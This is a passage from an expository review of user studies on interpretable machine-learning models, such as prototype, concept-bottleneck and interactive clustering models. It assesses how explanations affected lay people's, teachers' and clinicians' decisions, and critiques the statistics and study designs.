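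Ratings don't differ from performance in a consistent direction, so a researcher who has only ratings can't correct for the error. In the recipe experiment, people did better with prototypes but didn't prefer them. In the first apartment experiment, people were slightly more confident in the simple formula than in the opaque eight-feature model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but didn't follow it more closely. The difference in confidence wasn't significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices. In the bird and object studies, people's average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5 after they saw their scores. In the bicycle study, people did better with the curves and also rated them higher.

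Sunnie Kim and colleagues also asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would choose it. The average answers were 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses, 8.2 for medium-risk and 10.9 for high-risk. These figures are much larger than the 2-point margin that researchers often allow for performance retention. They may be unreliable as margins, because the participants had just accepted most of the wrong predictions they saw and may have been willing to give up accuracy for a benefit that the explanations didn't provide.

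Ratings are still the right measure for some claims. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that people may be more willing to adopt a simple model because it appeals to them. In their experiments, people who had any of the models estimated ordinary prices better than people without one. Someone who uses a model only because its formula is readable could therefore make better decisions, even if the formula doesn't help them understand the predictions.

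To test whether explanations help people catch errors, a researcher should show everyone the predictions and only half of them the explanations. The final decisions can then be scored against the true answers and against the model's own accuracy. The main difficulty is that a good model makes few errors. If it is right 95% of the time and each person judges 20 predictions, each person will see about one error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of errors caught, the study would need about

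(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 384

judgements of wrong predictions in each group, and so about 384 people per group.

If the researcher made a quarter of the predictions wrong, each person would see five errors and about 77 people per group might be enough, or somewhat more because answers from the same person are related to each other. But people trust a model less after they have seen it fail, which is why Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed their unusual apartments last. Participants who see this many errors will probably become suspicious, and may catch errors they would have missed in a model that is nearly always right.

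## Studies with expert users and interactive models

Most participants in the studies described so far needed no special knowledge. Anyone who cooks can recognize a chili from its ingredients, but few people could tell whether a patch of a medical scan looks like a malignant tumour. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) warns that people without the relevant training can hardly judge ProtoPNet's explanations of medical images and may be misled by them. The study therefore had a radiologist with 16 years of experience review the output for 30 images.

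An explanation can also be less useful to a specialist, who may already see what it points out. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of X-rays in which explanations could help non-experts in the task, but the experts did not improve significantly.

Experts' work also differs from the recipe experiment, in which each question had one right answer that people found in about half a minute. A teacher who sorts students' homework into groups has to decide which differences matter, and another teacher might reasonably want different groups. To test a model on such work, researchers need to let the user change the groups and measure whether the changes helped.

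### How users correct the clusters

*iBCM* (Kim, Glassman and colleagues, 2015) describes an interactive version of the Bayesian Case Model. The screen shows each cluster as a row, with the prototype on the left, stars beside its important features, and the other members on the right. Users can click a feature to mark it as important or unimportant, or make another item the prototype. After each change, they say whether they are "somewhat confident" or "very confident" in it.

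Each feature normally has a probability q of 0.8 of being important before the program looks at the data. If a user is somewhat confident that a feature matters in one cluster, the program replaces this probability with

min(1, H × 0.8),

where H is a constant greater than 1. If H is 1.2, the probability rises to 0.96 and the odds that the feature is important become six times as high. The data can still overrule the user. In the earlier example of a cluster with four green, three orange and three blue faces, the odds would still be about 200 to 1 against colour being important. But if H is 1.25 or more, the probability becomes 1 and the data no longer count, so the difference between "somewhat" and "very" confident depends on a constant that users never see. The formula also only raises the probability, so it doesn't cover someone who is somewhat confident that a feature is unimportant.

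If the user is very confident, the program sets the feature's switch to the user's choice and re-estimates only the cluster labels.

In both cases the program restarts its search close to what the user asked for. Suppose a user marks colour as important in a cluster with a yellow prototype. The program assigns the colour of every yellow item to that cluster, gives all other features random cluster labels, and then continues with Gibbs sampling. Without this restart, the sampler might stay near its old solution for a long time.

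The program also displays a message when the result conflicts with the user's request. If the user was only somewhat confident in the change, the program names the disputed feature and suggests repeating the change with high confidence. A very confident user can force a poor result, for instance by insisting on the length of films when the films don't form groups by length. The message can then describe what the cluster's members do have in common.

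### Ratings before and after interaction

Kim and colleagues tested the interactive model on 24 people, using simple figures that varied in two or three features, such as shape, pattern and colour. They built eight datasets that could form between two and five clusters in several equally good ways. Participants first said how they wanted to group the items. They then saw a grouping from the ordinary Bayesian Case Model and rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched what they wanted. Next they corrected the grouping, for which they could rerun the program up to 50 times, and rated the final result in the same way.

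The second ratings were significantly higher for all eight questions (p < 0.001). This suggests that people could use prototypes and important features to get the grouping they had in mind, without knowing anything about machine learning. Kim and colleagues report the test statistics but not the average ratings, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

Participants rated their satisfaction with a result they had just changed themselves. People may rate something more highly because they worked on it, and the participants also decided when to stop. The experiment had no comparison group that spent the same effort in another way, such as pressing a button for a new random grouping. Pressing the button would often have produced the grouping they wanted. If there are two equally good groupings, five random tries will include the intended one 97% of the time.

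There is also a problem with the statistics. Kim and colleagues say they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the 24 changes in rating by size. If rᵢ is the rank of person i's change and sᵢ is +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall, the test statistic is

z = Σ sᵢrᵢ / √(Σ rᵢ²).

This can never exceed the square root of the number of pairs, which is about 4.9 for 24 people, and it reaches that value only if every rating rises by the same amount. The published values run from 6.08 to 6.13, and even the lowest would require at least 37 pairs. The test or the number of observations must therefore differ from the description. The caption of the design table also mentions four groups of four people, which makes 16 rather than 24.

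The researchers may have used the rank-sum test, which treats the first and second ratings as if they came from different people. With 24 ratings in each set, its z-score can reach about 6.9. A value of 6.1 would then mean that almost everyone started with a grouping they didn't want. This would be surprising for the questions with two features and two clusters, where a random choice between shape and pattern should have satisfied about half the participants at the start.

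The ratings may still have risen despite the error. If all 24 people gave a higher second rating, the simplest test, which only counts rises and falls, would give a p-value of about one in eight million. But the published z-scores aren't a reliable measure of how strong the evidence is.

### A control for interaction

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 705 participants to work alone, with a model's prediction, with the prediction and its concepts, or with concepts that they could change to see how the prediction responded. This design provides the kind of control that the 24-person study lacked, although the participants were again lay people.

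In the first of two studies, people had to tell fraudulent emails from legitimate ones. The model used concepts such as time pressure and requests for a reply, and it correctly classified 80% of the emails each person saw.

| Support | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Prediction only | 81% |
| Prediction and fixed concepts | 83% |
| Prediction and editable concepts | 83% |

All three kinds of support helped, but they did not differ significantly, so the study detected no added benefit from letting participants change the concepts. Fixed concepts helped people resist the model's mistakes. On emails that the model misclassified, participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the prediction (p = 0.047).

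The second study asked people to distinguish two species of sparrow. Bogani and colleagues conclude from both studies that interaction can improve accuracy if the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify, and people actually interact with the model. The last condition needs caution because part of the analysis leaves out participants who could edit concepts but never did, and those who chose to edit them may have been more careful from the start.

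### Python teachers

For a more realistic test, Kim and colleagues combined the interactive model with OverCode, a program that gives variables with the same role the same name so that students' Python code is easier to compare. Each cluster's prototype was one student's solution, with important words such as "while" or "assert" outlined in red. In a pilot study, three teachers used the combined system to prepare grading guides and comments. They liked having examples to start from, but even one solution that didn't fit its cluster confused them. They also wanted to work with the structure of the code instead of single words.

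Kim reports a larger study in her thesis, with 12 people who had taught introductory Python. The study used 554 solutions from 48 homework assignments. Participants had to prepare a class on the homework by listing all the different approaches students had taken. For each assignment, they had two minutes to think of solutions themselves and ten minutes to explore the students' work. They did this for one practice assignment and four others.

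Each teacher used both the interactive model and the ordinary Bayesian Case Model, which was given a button that showed a new grouping. Kim had prepared 30 groupings for this button by running the program from different random starting points. This is a much better comparison than the one in the 24-person study, because both versions gave people something to do if they disliked the first result.

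This study also used ratings as its outcome. After trying both versions, participants compared them in a survey, and the results were statistically significant for 12 of the 15 questions. The table shows some of these results.

| Statement about the interactive model | p-value |
|---|---|
| It helped me more to explore the full range of solutions | < 0.001 |
| It helped me more to discover different types of solution | < 0.004 |
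| I liked it more | < 0.01 |
| I relied on it more to complete the task | 0.085 |
| It made me more productive | 0.09 |
| I saw more different types of solution with it | 0.35 |

The teachers clearly preferred the interactive version, but the last row, which is the closest to a factual report of what they found, shows no clear difference. Asking fifteen questions also makes it more likely that some result will be significant by chance. A standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.003, which only two of the eleven results that Kim lists are certain to meet. One is in the first row, and the other is the teachers' agreement that changing the important features was helpful.

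The lists of approaches that every participant wrote were better evidence, and the study had already collected them. Someone who didn't know which version each teacher had used could have counted the correct and distinct entries, and the counts could then have been compared between versions. Kim doesn't report doing this.

The teachers' comments suggest that the lists could have favoured either version. Several teachers valued being able to choose keywords and prototypes that suited their task. But one wrote that the ordinary model "forced me to look through all the different solution groups" and read the code instead of skimming it. Another had fewer insights with the ordinary model but felt more sure of them. If users skim more with the interactive model, they could enjoy it more but also overlook more. The interactive model may also matter more for larger collections, because the average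 assignment here had only about 12 solutions, if the 48 assignments were all different, and a teacher could read most of those in ten minutes.

### Summaries of autism records

Kim and colleagues tested the Mind the Gap Model, which lists the features that separate clusters, in a pilot study with three experts. They divided the autism diagnoses into three sets of about 20. Each expert saw one set as a spreadsheet of patients, another as k-means clusters, and the third as clusters from the Mind the Gap Model, and wrote a two- or three-sentence summary of each. Both kinds of cluster appeared as a grid of light and dark boxes, so the display didn't favour either model.

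All three experts said they couldn't summarize the raw records in five minutes. They found that the Mind the Gap Model saved time because it had already combined related diagnoses, and that it made differences easier to find. One expert strictly preferred it. Another found it easier to construct a narrative with but was satisfied with both models. The third liked its brevity but worried that it might lose information.

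Kim and colleagues also compared the summaries and found that those written with the Mind the Gap Model were similar to the k-means ones but slightly more compact. Writing summaries is real expert work, so they are a better outcome to study than preferences. But a compact summary can leave out something important, and the researchers don't report checking the summaries against the records. With three experts and three sets of diagnoses, a difference could also come from one expert's style or one easy set. The 2015 referee reports had prompted the researchers to let experts comment, and this study did so, but it is too small to show that the model improves the experts' work.

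### Doctors using interpretable models

Researchers have since measured the accuracy of experts' decisions, although few medical studies use a model that is interpretable by design. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a review of 371 studies, found only 21 that used one. Two studies from 2025 used such models in other areas of medicine and separated the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

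Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician to estimate the stage of pregnancy from each of 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads. The clinicians worked first alone, then with the predictions of an adapted ProtoPNet, and finally with its explanations, which compared parts of the image with parts of earlier images.

In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked six ophthalmologists to look for early diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in eye photographs. Their model was a version of BagNet, and its explanation was a set of up to 12 boxes around the parts of the photograph with the most evidence of disease.

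| Outcome | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, stage of pregnancy | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Correct decisions, eye disease | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Time per eye photograph | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

In both studies, most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction, and the explanation added a small gain that was not significant. If the studies had only compared doctors working alone with doctors who had the full system, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from the explanation.

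The ophthalmologists did work about a quarter faster with explanations. The boxes probably saved them from searching the whole photograph for tiny lesions, and about 95% of the boxes contained a lesion that specialists had marked. But if they always saw the photographs with explanations last, practice could explain part of the speedup.

Mild disease was the hardest to detect. The ophthalmologists were right about these cases 48% of the time alone, 62% with predictions and 73% with explanations. Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that explanations were most effective for difficult decisions, but the improvement from 62% to 73% was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). They also appear to have treated the 360 decisions in each condition as independent, although the decisions came from only six doctors, three of whom co-wrote the paper.

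They found no sign that the model's mistakes made the doctors worse. This is weak reassurance, because each condition included only 90 decisions about photographs the model had misclassified, so the 95% interval for a difference would be about 15 percentage points either way. Two-thirds of the study's photographs showed disease, compared with about a quarter in the collection they came from, so the results may not apply directly to routine screening.

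The average result in the pregnancy study does not show how much the effect of explanations varied between clinicians. With explanations, six clinicians became more accurate and four became less accurate, with changes ranging from an improvement of 7.1 days to a worsening of 4.6 days. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would improve.

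Several clinicians couldn't make sense of the comparisons. One complained that the boxes sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the front, and often seemed unrelated to the new image. Sonographers normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart, but with ProtoPNet they had to judge resemblance by eye. The retinopathy boxes marked lesions that ophthalmologists already look for. This may be why the explanations seemed more useful in the eye study, though the two studies also differed in the task and the model.

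The mismatch also limits what the pregnancy study can show about expert work. The clinicians were specialists in ultrasound but had no training in estimating the stage of a pregnancy without measurements. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so they would have done better by copying it, as would the people who estimated apartment prices.

Nicolson and colleagues compared the last two stages with a test for separate groups, which gave a p-value of 0.6. The same ten clinicians took part in both stages, so a paired test is more appropriate. A paired test on the published individual changes gives a p-value of about 0.35 and a 95% interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The study therefore can't rule out either a useful benefit or a small harm from explanations.

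The individual changes have a standard deviation of about 4.33 days. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of 1.36 days, the one observed, a study would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 4.33² / 1.36² ≈ 80 clinicians.

Showing each clinician more images would reduce the number of clinicians needed only if much of the variation in how clinicians respond to explanations comes from chance differences between images. If explanations really help some clinicians and hinder others, the researcher has to recruit more clinicians.
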